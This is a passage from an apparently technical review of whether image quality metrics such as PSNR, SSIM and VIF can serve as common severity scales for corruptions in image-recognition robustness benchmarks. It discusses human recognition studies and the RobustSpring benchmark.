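| High, above 3.75 | 28 | 0.58 | 8.7 |

The correlations within bands are lower partly because each band covers a narrower range of quality, which would reduce the correlation even if the underlying relationship were the same throughout. The errors are better evidence than the correlations. Pictures of medium quality ranged in usefulness from 21, not far above the recognition threshold, to 115, which is better than the original. A fifth of them scored above 90, and most of those had been high-pass filtered.

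At equal smoothing strength, adding the filter lowered perceived quality by 0.53 points on average but left the usefulness of most photographs unchanged. In the skiing photograph it increased usefulness, because it put halos around edges and made the skier stand out. Viewers found the filtered picture more informative than the original, although its quality was only medium. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS can't represent this improvement, because an exact copy of the original already gets the best possible score.

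Rouse and colleagues point out that people may also have judged by quality when two pictures seemed equally informative. This would make usefulness and quality agree more closely in the data than they really do.

The low-quality band is the most relevant to a robustness benchmark because recognition fails there. Rouse and colleagues also found the closest linear relationship between quality and usefulness in this band, perhaps because people judge a very bad picture by whether they can make out anything in it. But a picture goes from unrecognizable to recognizable entirely within the band, between about 1 and 2.25 on the five-point scale. If a benchmark builder spaced five severity levels evenly over perceived quality, people could name the objects at the three mildest levels nearly every time, and almost all the change in recognizability would happen in the last two.

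### Separating recognizable from unrecognizable pictures

A metric can predict recognizability without predicting quality, so Rouse and colleagues also tested metrics directly on recognition. The first column of numbers below gives the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen recognizable picture better than a randomly chosen unrecognizable one. Guessing would give 0.5. The second column gives rank correlations with usefulness for the 163 pictures in the previous table, and the third gives rank correlations with quality for all 243. The paper's own contour measure finds the edges in both pictures and counts the pixels where they differ, relative to the number of edge pixels in the original.

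| Metric | Recognizable or not | Usefulness | Perceived quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.768 | 0.520 | 0.598 |
| SSIM | 0.924 | 0.862 | 0.870 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.935 | 0.731 | 0.713 |
| VIF | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.929 |
| Contour measure (Canny edge detector) | 0.980 | 0.937 | 0.914 |

VIF follows usefulness more closely than people's quality ratings do (0.959 against 0.919). Some quality metrics could therefore still serve as a scale of recognizability even though the second premise fails, and later experiments with human participants tested VIF as such a scale.

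The first column overstates how useful all the metrics would be for building a benchmark, because at least 80 of the 243 pictures were far beyond recognition and most metrics can separate those from clear pictures. Pictures near the recognition threshold are harder to classify and matter more. PSNR and both versions of SSIM did worse than VIF mainly because they gave the high-pass-filtered pictures far too low scores, so any cut-off that suited the other four distortion types would have rejected filtered pictures that people recognized.

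The choice of distortions is a more serious limitation. All five types mainly remove detail, and none adds noise, fog or snow, or changes overall brightness or contrast. Noise creates false edges, which the contour measure would count as damage even if the viewer could still recognize the object. VIF's lead may not hold for these corruptions.

Earlier work from the same group also linked recognition to fine detail. In *Quantifying the use of structure in cognitive tasks*, Rouse and Hemami (2007) found that pictures built up from mathematical components became meaningful once the share of high-frequency content, which conveys shape, passed a seemingly fixed level. *Analyzing the role of visual structure in the recognition of natural image* (Rouse and Hemami, 2008) compared metrics with recognition thresholds and found that modifying the correlation component of multi-scale SSIM improved its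 predictions of those thresholds. In the 2011 data, removing the mean-brightness comparison from ordinary SSIM raised its linear correlation with usefulness from 0.85 to 0.92.

Adjusting a metric to predict quality better can make it worse at predicting usefulness. *Natural Image Utility Assessment Using Image Contours* (Rouse and Hemami, 2009) compared VIF with a modified version that gives coarse patterns more weight. On 0–100 scales, the modification cut the error in predicting quality from 7.9 points to 4.2 but raised the error in predicting usefulness from 7.3 to 12.2.

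The two versions differed in the same direction in the 2011 study, but not significantly. The two studies are also not fully independent. The 90 pictures in the 2009 paper match one session of the 2011 study in number and types of distortion, so the usefulness data are probably the same, although the quality ratings came from a different procedure.

### Images rebuilt from gradients

A test from privacy research is closer to naming objects. Training a network on an image produces gradients, which are used to adjust the network's weights. An attacker who intercepts the gradients can sometimes rebuild the image from them. Researchers often use PSNR or SSIM to measure how much the rebuilt image reveals, assuming that a closer copy reveals more.

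Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) checked this assumption in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* by asking people what they could recognize. For each of five datasets, they attacked 14 classifiers and collected judgments of 100 to 700 reconstructed images per classifier. Five people judged each image, and the majority answer counted. For the three datasets of ordinary objects, people chose a class from a shortlist (20 entries for CIFAR-100) or answered "none". For faces and dog breeds, people said whether the reconstructed image and an original showed the same person or breed. The researchers included mismatched pairs to discourage automatic agreement.

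They then ranked the 14 classifiers by how often people recognized the rebuilt images, and compared this ranking with the ranking from each metric's average score. The table gives the rank correlations, with signs set so that 1 means perfect agreement. Sun and colleagues trained the SemSim metric for the purpose.

| Dataset | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small object images | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
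| Caltech-101, objects | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Imagenette, ten easy ImageNet classes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| CelebA, faces | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Stanford Dogs, breeds | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

LPIPS has no consistent advantage over PSNR here, although it predicts much better than PSNR which patch people will say looks closer to an original. A correlation of 0.54 across 14 classifiers has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.8, so the order of the three older metrics on any one dataset is unreliable. Some of the values also look doubtful. LPIPS has the same value to four decimal places on the first two datasets, and without ties, the PSNR value for Caltech-101 is possible with ten ranked classifiers but not with 14.

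These correlations compare averages over hundreds of images, so they don't test whether two images with equal scores are equally recognizable. In one of the paper's examples, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all give a better score to a reconstruction that people couldn't recognize than to another reconstruction of the same image that they could. The damage in these images is also unlike anything in ImageNet-C, so the study is better evidence against a general link between quality scores and recognition than for any particular error in how the metrics score blur or fog.

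SemSim was trained directly on the recognition judgments to place each original closer to its recognizable reconstructions than to its unrecognizable ones. For each row of the table, it was trained only on the other four datasets, and it still ranked first in every row. This is encouraging for building a metric of recognizability, but Sun and colleagues expect SemSim to do worse on very different images. It would need new tests, and probably new human labels, before it could be used to set severity levels for snow or fog.

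Another option is to count how many rebuilt images a separate classifier labels correctly. Sun and colleagues ranked the 14 attacked networks on CIFAR-100 this way. The Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.70 for a classifier that was 82% accurate on clean images and 0.50 for one that was 65% accurate, compared with 0.47 for PSNR. Kendall's correlation usually gives lower values than Spearman's. The classifier test may be good enough for comparing privacy risks, but in a robustness benchmark it would again depend on the kind of system it is meant to grade.

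### Parts, sizes and rival names

Most of these metrics average damage over the whole image, while recognition may depend on a small part of it. A mug might differ from a bowl only by its handle. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a white snowflake measuring 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.8% of the area. If it lands on a surface with a brightness of 0.3, the PSNR is 24.1 dB whether that surface is the handle or the table, but only covering the handle stops a viewer from recognizing the mug.

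The contour measure in the 2011 study had similar errors. In a photograph of two birds in a cage, the strong edges of the bars survived heavy distortion, but people were presumably looking at the birds, so the measure rated the distorted versions as more useful than people did. In the skiing photograph, the edge detector found many faint contours in the snow, and even light distortion erased them, so the measure rated the distorted versions too low. Leaving out both photographs reduced the measure's error in predicting usefulness from 13.3 points to 9.3.

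Recognizability also depends on the object's size. Johnson's criteria, a long-standing guideline for military sensors, predict whether an observer can detect, recognize or identify a target from the number of light–dark cycles that the sensor resolves across the target's narrowest dimension. ImageNet-C's strongest defocus blur wipes out stripes about 16 pixels apart and leaves only faint traces of finer ones, so a dog 160 pixels high keeps about ten cycles, while one 40 pixels high keeps between two and three. The two photographs could still have the same PSNR or SSIM if differences in their backgrounds offset the effect of the dogs' sizes on the score.

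Rouse and colleagues used only photographs with large, conspicuous subjects. They expect that people would need better picture quality to recognize something small, such as a flower pot in the background of their picture of a boy and a cat. The close relationship they found between quality and usefulness might therefore be weaker in ImageNet, where objects vary more in size.

Recognition also depends on which labels the viewer has to choose between. Viewers may still recognize a heavily blurred husky as a dog even if they can't tell it from a malamute, but a metric gives the image the same score for both tasks. In the privacy study, PSNR, LPIPS and SemSim all had their lowest correlations on dog breeds, and Sun and colleagues suspect that people's uncertainty about breeds added noise to the judgments.

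Finally, recognizability doesn't fall evenly as damage grows. It stays close to 100% over a long range and then drops steeply, while most metrics change gradually. An S-shaped curve describes this roughly:

$$R(q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(q-m)/w}}$$

Here $q$ is a damage score from 0 to 1, $m$ is the score at which half of viewers name the object, and $w$ sets how gradually recognition falls as $q$ rises. Suppose $w$ is 0.05 for both blur and noise, but $m$ is 0.5 for blur and 0.6 for noise. At a score of 0.3, viewers name 98% of the blurred objects and almost 100% of the noisy ones. At 0.55, they name 27% and 73%. The same small error in the scale makes almost no difference at light severity but a difference of 46 percentage points near the threshold.

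### A high correlation with a 40-point gap

A high correlation between a metric and recognizability can hide such a gap. The following invented figures show the percentage of viewers who name the object correctly at five values of a damage score, for two corruption types.

| Damage score (invented data) | Noise | Blur | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| 0.3 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
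| 0.5 | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| 0.7 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 0.9 | 25% | 5% | 20 points |

Across all ten results, the correlation between score and recognition is −0.91, for both the values and their ranks, with recognition falling as damage rises. Although this correlation is strong, at a score of 0.7 viewers name three times as many noisy objects as blurred ones. Recognition is 60% at a score of 0.7 for noise and about 0.46 for blur.

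The correlation is high because heavier corruption of any type worsens both the score and recognition. It strengthens to −0.94 if each type also includes a clean image that everyone recognizes, with a score of 0, and a destroyed image that nobody recognizes, with a score of 1. The gap at a score of 0.7 is still 40 points. The correlation of 0.92 between quality and usefulness in the 2011 study has the same weakness, because its images range from barely recognizable pictures to near-perfect copies.

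A better analysis adds the corruption type as a second predictor. In the invented data, let $t$ be 1 for noise and 0 for blur, and fit

$$R = a + bq + ct$$

The fitted value of $c$ is 21 percentage points, the average advantage of noise over blur at the same score. For a metric that met condition (b), it would be close to 0. The size of $c$ is the figure to report, because adding the type raises the share of variation explained only from 83% to 93%, which looks like a minor improvement. The analysis should also let the slope differ between types, because the gap in the table widens and then narrows. Otherwise, an advantage for noise at low scores could cancel out an advantage for blur at high scores.

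An experimenter can also compare recognition directly by choosing noise and blur settings with the same score and asking people to name the objects. Each viewer should see only one version of each photograph. Rouse and colleagues cite work by Bruner and Potter in which people who began with a very degraded picture tended to hold on to wrong guesses as it became clearer. The thresholds in the 2011 study may therefore be too high, because its participants saw every picture improve from an unrecognizable start.

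A study needs about 330 answers per corruption type to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, such as 75% versus 65%. This assumes independent answers, so a study that reuses a few photographs would need more. To show that two types are equally recognizable, a study needs to report a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any gap that would matter to the benchmark. Finding no significant difference in a small sample isn't enough. The study should also use scores from the range where recognition is falling. At a score of 0.1 in the invented data, noise and blur differ by only 2 points, so a test there would make even this metric look well calibrated.

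## Visual information fidelity as a severity scale, tested on people

In Rouse and colleagues' study of useful pictures, VIF separated recognizable from unrecognizable images better than PSNR or SSIM, but none of the images had noise, fog or frost. Two later studies, by overlapping teams at the universities of Toronto and Waterloo, turned VIF into a severity scale and asked people to recognize objects in images with many more types of corruption. These two studies come closest to testing whether images with equal VIF scores are equally recognizable.

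### How much information gets through

Hamid Sheikh and Alan Bovik introduced VIF in *Image Information and Visual Quality* (2006). They model seeing as a transmission in which the clean photograph is the signal, the corruption damages it, and the viewer's visual system adds noise. VIF estimates how much information about the clean photograph reaches the viewer, as a share of what would reach them without the corruption.

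The software splits both images into sub-bands, each of which holds detail of one size and orientation. The numbers in a sub-band are called wavelet coefficients. They are close to zero in smooth sky and large around edges, so the model treats each clean coefficient $c_i$ as a random draw from a bell curve whose variance $C_i$ changes from place to place. It then describes any corruption as a loss of strength plus added noise:

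$$d_i = g_i c_i + v_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the degraded coefficient, $g_i$ is the share of the signal that survives, and $v_i$ is random noise with variance $n_i$. The software estimates $g_i$ and $n_i$ by comparing the two images in each small area. Lower contrast reduces $g_i$ everywhere, blur reduces it mainly in the fine sub-bands, and sensor noise raises $n_i$. The viewer's visual system adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a constant in the software. Treating coefficients one at a time (the full metric groups neighbouring ones into blocks), the ratio is

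$$\mathrm{VIF} = \frac{\sum_i \log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{g_i^2C_i}{n_i+\sigma^2}\right)}{\sum_i \log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{C_i}{\sigma^2}\right)}$$

An exact copy scores 1, and an image that has lost all the information in the original scores 0. Raising the contrast without adding noise can push the score above 1, because $g_i$ is then greater than 1 and the signal stands out more clearly from the noise in the viewer's visual system. *Image Information and Visual Quality* presents this as an advantage over older metrics, because people often prefer the enhanced picture.

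A severity scale needs a number that grows with damage, so the Toronto and Waterloo researchers use visual change:

$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\;1-\mathrm{VIF})$$

The floor at 0 treats every enhanced picture as undamaged.

VIF is more closely related to SSIM than it appears from its formula. Seshadrinathan and Bovik showed that VIF's predecessor, the information fidelity criterion, always rises and falls with SSIM's structure term when both are computed within sub-bands. VIF also compares contrast.

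### Noise, contrast, two dogs and a bird

The two metrics nevertheless differ greatly in which corruptions they score as equally severe. For coefficients whose variance is 100 times that of the viewer's noise, halving the contrast gives a VIF of 0.71, while adding noise with half the signal's variance gives 0.24. Both changes scored 0.8 in the earlier SSIM example.

The formula also shows which noise VIF equates with which loss of contrast. Keeping a share $k$ of the contrast gives the same score as adding noise of variance

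$$n = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k^2}-1\right)$$

and $C_i$ has dropped out, so the match is the same for every photograph. This is a real improvement on pixel difference, which needed a different contrast setting for each photograph. The match itself is strange, though. Suppose the viewer's noise has a standard deviation of one brightness step out of 255. ImageNet-C's lightest Gaussian noise, at about 20 steps, then matches a contrast of 5%, which is the benchmark's harshest contrast setting.

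VIF ranks the two dog photographs correctly by severity, whereas PSNR ranked them the wrong way round. The overexposed grey dog has a $\Delta_v$ of 0 because adding a constant to every pixel changes no wavelet coefficient. The white dog on snow has a $\Delta_v$ close to 1 because clipping removes nearly all its shading.

VIF does badly on the photograph of the bird against smooth sky. With the earlier window variances as $C_i$ and the same viewer noise, the lightest Gaussian noise gives a $\Delta_v$ of about 0.93 because it swamps the faint texture of the sky, while erasing the bird completely gives about 0.21. Replacing the whole photograph with plain grey does give the worst possible $\Delta_v$, 1, whereas SSIM rated plain grey as milder than the noise. But as with SSIM, a blur with the same $\Delta_v$ as this noise could still remove the bird.

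The model does not cover geometric corruptions. If the striped fur from the SSIM example shifts by a quarter of the stripe spacing, the software estimates a $g_i$ of about 0 and counts the displaced fur as noise, so $\Delta_v$ approaches 1 even though the dog looks the same. This makes $\Delta_v$ unsuitable for elastic transformation. Frosted glass blur, which swaps nearby pixels before smoothing them, is a borderline case.

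### Where people begin to miss cars

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) wanted a testable safety requirement that a change to an image shouldn't affect a machine's decisions if it doesn't affect people's. To set this requirement, they had to find the largest $\Delta_v$ that leaves people's decisions unaffected. In their version, $\Delta_v$ is also 0 when a second metric, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, indicates that the change is invisible.

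About 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose "car" or "not car". A noise pattern followed each picture to limit further processing in the brain. For each of eight corruption types, the researchers corrupted 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random settings, and five people judged every image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This produced 40,000 answers on corrupted images and 40,000 on the originals.

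Hu and colleagues then sorted the images by $\Delta_v$, divided the range into equal intervals and smoothed the results. They set one threshold where people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals, and a second where people's answers start to differ from the ones they gave for the originals. They repeated the experiment with four corruption types on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide.

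| Corruption type | ImageNet: accuracy falls | ImageNet: answers change | CIFAR-10: accuracy falls | CIFAR-10: answers change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Shifted colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
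| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

The thresholds in the first column run from 0.48 to 0.98, whereas on a common scale of recognizability they would be about the same. Even excluding the two colour changes, people begin to make mistakes when 23% of the modelled information is left under reduced contrast, but only when 2% is left under defocus blur. At a $\Delta_v$ of 0.85, reduced contrast has already lowered people's accuracy somewhat, but noise has not. A benchmark that matched these two corruptions at that value would make contrast the harder one.

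The second decimal place doesn't mean much, since Hu and colleagues give the brightness thresholds as 0.80 and 0.86 elsewhere in the paper. The thresholds also depend on how many answers fall in each interval, because a small sample can only reveal a large drop in accuracy. If people get 95% of the originals right, accuracy in an interval with 50 answers has to fall to 88% before a one-sided test at the 5% level detects it. With 500 answers, a fall to about 93% is enough.

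The contrast row is especially doubtful. There are only two possible answers, so every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For answers to start changing at 0.28 while accuracy holds until 0.77, the two kinds of change would have to cancel out across about half the scale. The baseline may be the problem. Hu and colleagues measured normal consistency on the least-changed 5% of pairs, about 50 photographs per type, and a few unusually steady answers there would make later answers look inconsistent.

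The accuracy threshold also varies with image size. For JPEG compression, it is 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, so the scale fails condition (d), that equal scores mean the same across datasets. Hu and colleagues say that the thresholds don't carry over to a different distribution of images. Within ImageNet, they compared results from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, to those from the full set and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the results are stable within ImageNet, because the full set contains both subsets.

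Deciding whether a picture contains a car is also easier than naming the object, since a blurred shape on a road might be enough. The thresholds only mark where accuracy starts to fall, so two corruption types with the same threshold could still differ greatly at the point where accuracy has fallen halfway.

### Whole curves for 14 corruption types

In a follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured recognition over the whole range of $\Delta_v$, testing 7,718 people on 14 corruption types. Nine came from the ImageNet-C code: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, brightness and frost. The other five were uniform noise, plain blur, median blur, colour jitter and changes in hue and saturation. The conference version (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same numbers of people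 and corruption types. The more detailed figures below are from the 2024 preprint.

People again saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, but now chose among 16 everyday categories. The experiment collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals. For the neural networks, the software grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the same 16 categories. This task comes much closer to measuring recognizability than the car test, although people might recognize more if they had longer to look.

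To test a network on one corruption type, Shen and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Pick a photograph and a parameter value at random, corrupt the photograph and compute its $\Delta_v$.
2. Repeat this for 50,000 images and sort them into 40 bins by $\Delta_v$.
3. In each bin with enough images, work out the share that the network classifies correctly.
4. Fit a smooth curve that can only fall as $\Delta_v$ rises, starting from the accuracy on clean images.
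5. Take the area under the curve between 0 and 1 as the robustness score.

The same method turns people's answers into an accuracy curve. The area under the curve is the average accuracy when every degree of visual change counts equally, so it doesn't matter if the random settings produce many more images in one bin than in another. In ImageNet-C, the average depends on how much visual change the five hand-picked settings produce.

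Shen and colleagues checked how much of the $\Delta_v$ range each test set covers, counting a bin as covered if it contains at least 20 images.

| Corruption type | ImageNet-C | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
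| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

(The percentages are multiples of 1/39, probably because the sorting rule reserves the fortieth bin for a $\Delta_v$ of exactly 1.)

Almost no images with Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C have a $\Delta_v$ below 0.5, which fits the calculation above, where even the lightest level scored as severe. The benchmark's defocus blur images all fall between 0.2 and 0.8, so even the strongest are below the 0.98 at which people began to miss cars. Level 5 therefore corresponds to different values of $\Delta_v$ for different corruption types.

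The new test set also has gaps. Uniform sampling of the parameter produces few lightly damaged images for shot and impulse noise, because the damage grows very quickly with the parameter. Shen and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the area under the curve, since the curve starts at a known point and can only fall. That is reasonable for the overall score, but the curve is interpolated in the gaps, so it is unreliable for comparing two corruptions at a particular $\Delta_v$ there.

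### Which models moved

Covering more of the severity range changed some rankings. Under Gaussian noise, two versions of the NoisyMix network have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the newer one has a larger area under its curve. The network SIN was trained on photographs repainted in artistic styles, and SIN_IN_IN was also trained on ordinary photographs. SIN beats SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C but loses to it on the new measure.

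Shen and colleagues attribute these changes to the lack of lighter noise in ImageNet-C. They call the resulting evaluation biased, but whether it is depends on the benchmark's purpose. A test with many nearly clean images gives more weight to clean accuracy, which presumably helps SIN_IN_IN. Someone testing a network for use with a very noisy camera might prefer ImageNet-C's ranking. Averaging uniformly over $\Delta_v$ is also a choice of weighting, and Shen and colleagues mention that heavy snow could deserve more weight for a network used in the Arctic.

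They also define two indices that compare a network to people. Let $A_h$ and $A_m$ be the areas under the human and model curves, $A_{h>m}$ the area by which people lead where they do better, and $A_{m>h}$ the area by which the model leads where it does better. Then

$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1-\frac{A_{h>m}}{A_h}, \qquad \mathrm{MRSI} = \frac{A_{m>h}}{A_m}$$

The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) is 1 when the model is at least as good as people at every $\Delta_v$. The model robustness superiority index (MRSI) is above 0 when the model beats people at some $\Delta_v$. On frost, a standard ResNet-50 has an area of 0.429, an HMRI of 0.521 and an MRSI of 0.011, so it achieves about half of what people achieve and beats them only slightly, in part of the range.

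Under Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks reached an accuracy HMRI of 1, although the best three, including the large self-supervised model DINOv2, beat people above a $\Delta_v$ of 0.85. The gap between people and networks was largest for blur. These networks date from 2023 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's best models, but the human curves don't go out of date in the same way.

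The two indices also give the human area, $A_m(1-\mathrm{MRSI})/\mathrm{HMRI}$. For frost, this is 0.81 using either ResNet-50's or SIN's figures, and for glass blur it is 0.82 using either. People therefore get more than 80% right on average over the whole scale, compared with 6% for guessing among 16 categories. If they got 95% right up to a $\Delta_v$ of 0.8, they would have to average about 25% over the last fifth of the scale to reach 0.81 for frost. With five levels spaced evenly along $\Delta_v$, people would be almost unaffected at most of them.

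### Curves that agree within noise and within blur

Shen and colleagues plotted human accuracy against $\Delta_v$ for all 14 types, which is a direct test of condition (b). Every curve falls slowly at first and then much faster after a turning point. They found two groups whose members had statistically indistinguishable curves:

- **Noise:** shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform noise.
- **Blur:** plain, median, Gaussian, glass and defocus blur.

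The other five types (motion blur, brightness, frost, hue and saturation, and colour jitter) didn't fit either group. Their curves turn at different points and fall at different rates. VIF therefore works as a common scale only within a family of similar corruptions. The earlier car experiment fits this pattern, with thresholds of 0.91 for noise and 0.98 for defocus blur, although its small samples make the difference uncertain.

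Frost and glass blur show the need to compare whole curves. The areas under their human curves are nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.82, but frost is not in the blur group. A benchmark that equalized only the average human accuracy across levels would miss this difference.

Surprisingly, the group of blurs excludes motion blur. Motion blur smears detail along one direction and leaves detail across that direction largely intact, whereas the five grouped blurs damage detail in all directions. VIF adds up the information from all orientations, so it can give the same total to a directional smear and an even softening that hide different details. This explanation is a guess, but the exclusion suggests that a builder can't rely on the names of corruption types to tell which ones belong together.

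### How much the agreement proves

Shen and colleagues call two curves similar if their 83% confidence intervals overlap. The choice of 83% is sensible because it makes the rule close to an ordinary test at the 5% level. If two independent estimates have equal standard errors, their 83% intervals just touch when the estimates differ by about 1.94 standard errors of the difference. But overlap only means the experiment didn't detect a difference.

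The sample could miss a fairly large difference in accuracy between corruption types. If the 70,000 answers were spread evenly over 14 types and 40 bins, each type would have 125 answers per bin. At 75% accuracy, the standard error would be 3.9 percentage points, and two 83% intervals would overlap until the estimates were 10.6 points apart. A test would detect a difference between 75% and 65% accuracy only about 41% of the time. Smoothing improves the odds of detection by pooling neighbouring bins, but having several people judge the same photograph lowers them because the answers aren't independent.

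On the other hand, the curves overlap along their whole length, so a systematic gap of 20 or 30 points between two kinds of noise would probably have shown up. The evidence supports using one $\Delta_v$ scale within each group as a good approximation, but it doesn't show that people find the corruptions in a group equally hard.

The noise result was also fairly easy to achieve. Gaussian and uniform noise of the same variance have the same PSNR and look much alike, so PSNR might well have aligned them too. The result for the blur group is more impressive, because median filtering, defocus blur and frosted glass damage an image in different ways.

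Shen and colleagues believe that corruptions people can't tell apart also affect recognition equally, and they propose a quick way to find more of them. Participants see pairs of corrupted images and say whether the same corruption produced both. If they do no better than chance, researchers can reuse one corruption's human curve for the other. Shen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 5 minutes, compared with 5.55 hours for the full recognition test. They accept that the shortcut would miss corruptions that look different but are equally harmful. Those pairs matter most for a common scale, because corruptions such as fog and noise don't look alike.

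Corruptions that affect people similarly don't always affect neural networks similarly. Below a $\Delta_v$ of 0.8, the networks did about equally well on Gaussian and uniform noise. Above it, they did better on uniform noise, although people's curves for the two were indistinguishable. A robustness benchmark should reveal this kind of difference.

Many corruption types are still untested. Shen and colleagues covered eight of ImageNet-C's 15 standard types, leaving out fog, snow, zoom blur and the whole digital group, which includes JPEG compression and contrast. The car experiment provides thresholds for JPEG compression and contrast but no curves, and it also left out fog. PSNR and LPIPS give very different severities for fog, so it is unfortunate that there are no human responses to compare with VIF's score.

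### Why VIF and not LPIPS

Shen and colleagues chose VIF partly because it is well established, quick to compute, and still competitive with newer metrics at predicting quality ratings. They accept that LPIPS and DISTS may handle a wider range of corruptions, but point out that a learned metric's range may depend unpredictably on its training data. VIF's range follows from its formula, which can handle any corruption that amounts locally to a weaker signal plus Gaussian noise.

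The last reason is the best one, because VIF contains no trained classifier and so avoids the circularity of grading networks with a network's features. But a clearly defined scope only helps if the corruptions fall within it, and Shen and colleagues' statement that all 14 are "well within this scope" seems too generous. Frost overlays a picture of ice crystals on the photograph, and the crystals' edges are quite unlike Gaussian noise. Brightness damages the image through clipping, which erases detail in the lightest areas and leaves the rest intact. Both corruptions fell outside the two groups, as one might expect if VIF's model describes them poorly, although impulse noise isn't Gaussian either and it stayed with the other noises.

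Agreement with quality ratings is weaker support, because perceived quality can differ from recognition, as it did for the high-pass-filtered pictures. The study also does not show that VIF is a better severity scale than LPIPS, since it plotted the human curves only against $\Delta_v$. Shen and colleagues have released the human answers and suggest trying other metrics. Plotting the same answers against LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR would show whether any of them brings frost, noise and blur closer to a single curve, with no new human testing.

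## Rebuilding and reweighting corruption suites

Researchers have not yet found a metric that makes images equally hard to recognize under every corruption type, but benchmark builders still have to choose severities. Some have replaced hand-picked levels with settings that hold a measurable quantity equal, such as similarity to the original image or a classifier's error rate. Researchers can also keep the old images and use a metric to reweight each level in the average.

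### Equal SSIM, except for noise

*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss et al., 2025) uses SSIM to match the severity of 20 corruption types. It applies them to 2,000 computer-generated frames to test networks that estimate depth and motion from video. Each type has only one severity, because one network's results on all 20 can already fill 2.1 terabytes.

Oei and colleagues tuned each corruption until its SSIM reached a target. The target was 0.7 for 16 types, whose final values lie between 0.70 and 0.75, and 0.2 for the four noise types. SSIM reacts more strongly to noise than to blur, so they chose the lower target to make the damage look about equally strong, in effect putting visual judgment ahead of the metric for these four types.

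| Corruption type | SSIM | Setting | Closest ImageNet-C setting | Change in SEA-RAFT's motion estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.70 | 0.39 added | Level 4 | 0.21 pixels |
| Contrast | 0.70 | 16% kept | Between levels 3 and 4 | 0.75 pixels |
| JPEG compression | 0.70 | Quality 6 | Harsher than level 5 | 4.02 pixels |
| Gaussian noise | 0.20 | Standard deviation 0.115 | Level 2 | 1.49 pixels |

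Without the exception, the noise would have been very faint. If a whole frame behaved like a single SSIM window, raising the score from 0.2 to 0.7 would require cutting the noise's standard deviation to about a third of its value, or 0.04, which is half that of ImageNet-C's lightest noise.

Smooth areas probably cause much of the mismatch, as they did in the photograph of the bird against the sky. Keeping 16% of the contrast gives an SSIM of about 0.31 in a window with plenty of detail, but these frames average 0.70.

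Oei and colleagues checked their targets with a small user study. Participants saw a clean frame beside three versions with the same corruption, at SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and picked the one that looked most "reasonably" corrupted, meaning clearly degraded but still close to the original. They picked the benchmark's own setting in 87% of 140 choices across five corruption types.

This supports the general strength of the corruptions, but nobody compared noise with blur, so the study can't show that noise at 0.2 is as severe as blur at 0.7. The benchmark's noise setting was also the strongest available, so people might have accepted even stronger noise.

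The table's last column shows how far each corruption shifts the motion estimates of SEA-RAFT, one of nine motion networks in the comparison. At the same SSIM of 0.70, JPEG compression shifts them 19 times as much as brightness does, and rain shifts them by 16.73 pixels. Excluding the pixels covered by raindrops, which really do move, changes the networks' scores by at most 5%. A benchmark is supposed to reveal such differences, but equal SSIM doesn't show whether SEA-RAFT is especially weak on compression or the compressed frames are simply worse.

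The matching also affects how Oei and colleagues define robustness. They start with the change in a network's output divided by the pixel difference between the clean and corrupted images. They then drop the division, arguing that matching by SSIM has already made the images differ by similar amounts. But images with equal SSIM can have different pixel differences, and the noise doesn't have the same SSIM as the other corruptions. Ignoring clipping, the brightness setting changes each pixel by 0.39, while the noise has a root-mean-square difference of 0.115. Noise affects SEA-RAFT 7 times as much as brightness does without dividing by the pixel difference, and 24 times as much with the division.

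Dropping the division does not affect comparisons between two networks on the same corruption, since the divisor would be the same for both. But without it, a few corruption types can dominate an average over all types. Rain and snow account for about three quarters of FlowNet2's average, and the network ranks eighth of nine by mean but third by median. Oei and colleagues publish both rankings and a third based on pairwise comparisons.

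### Distance between sets of images

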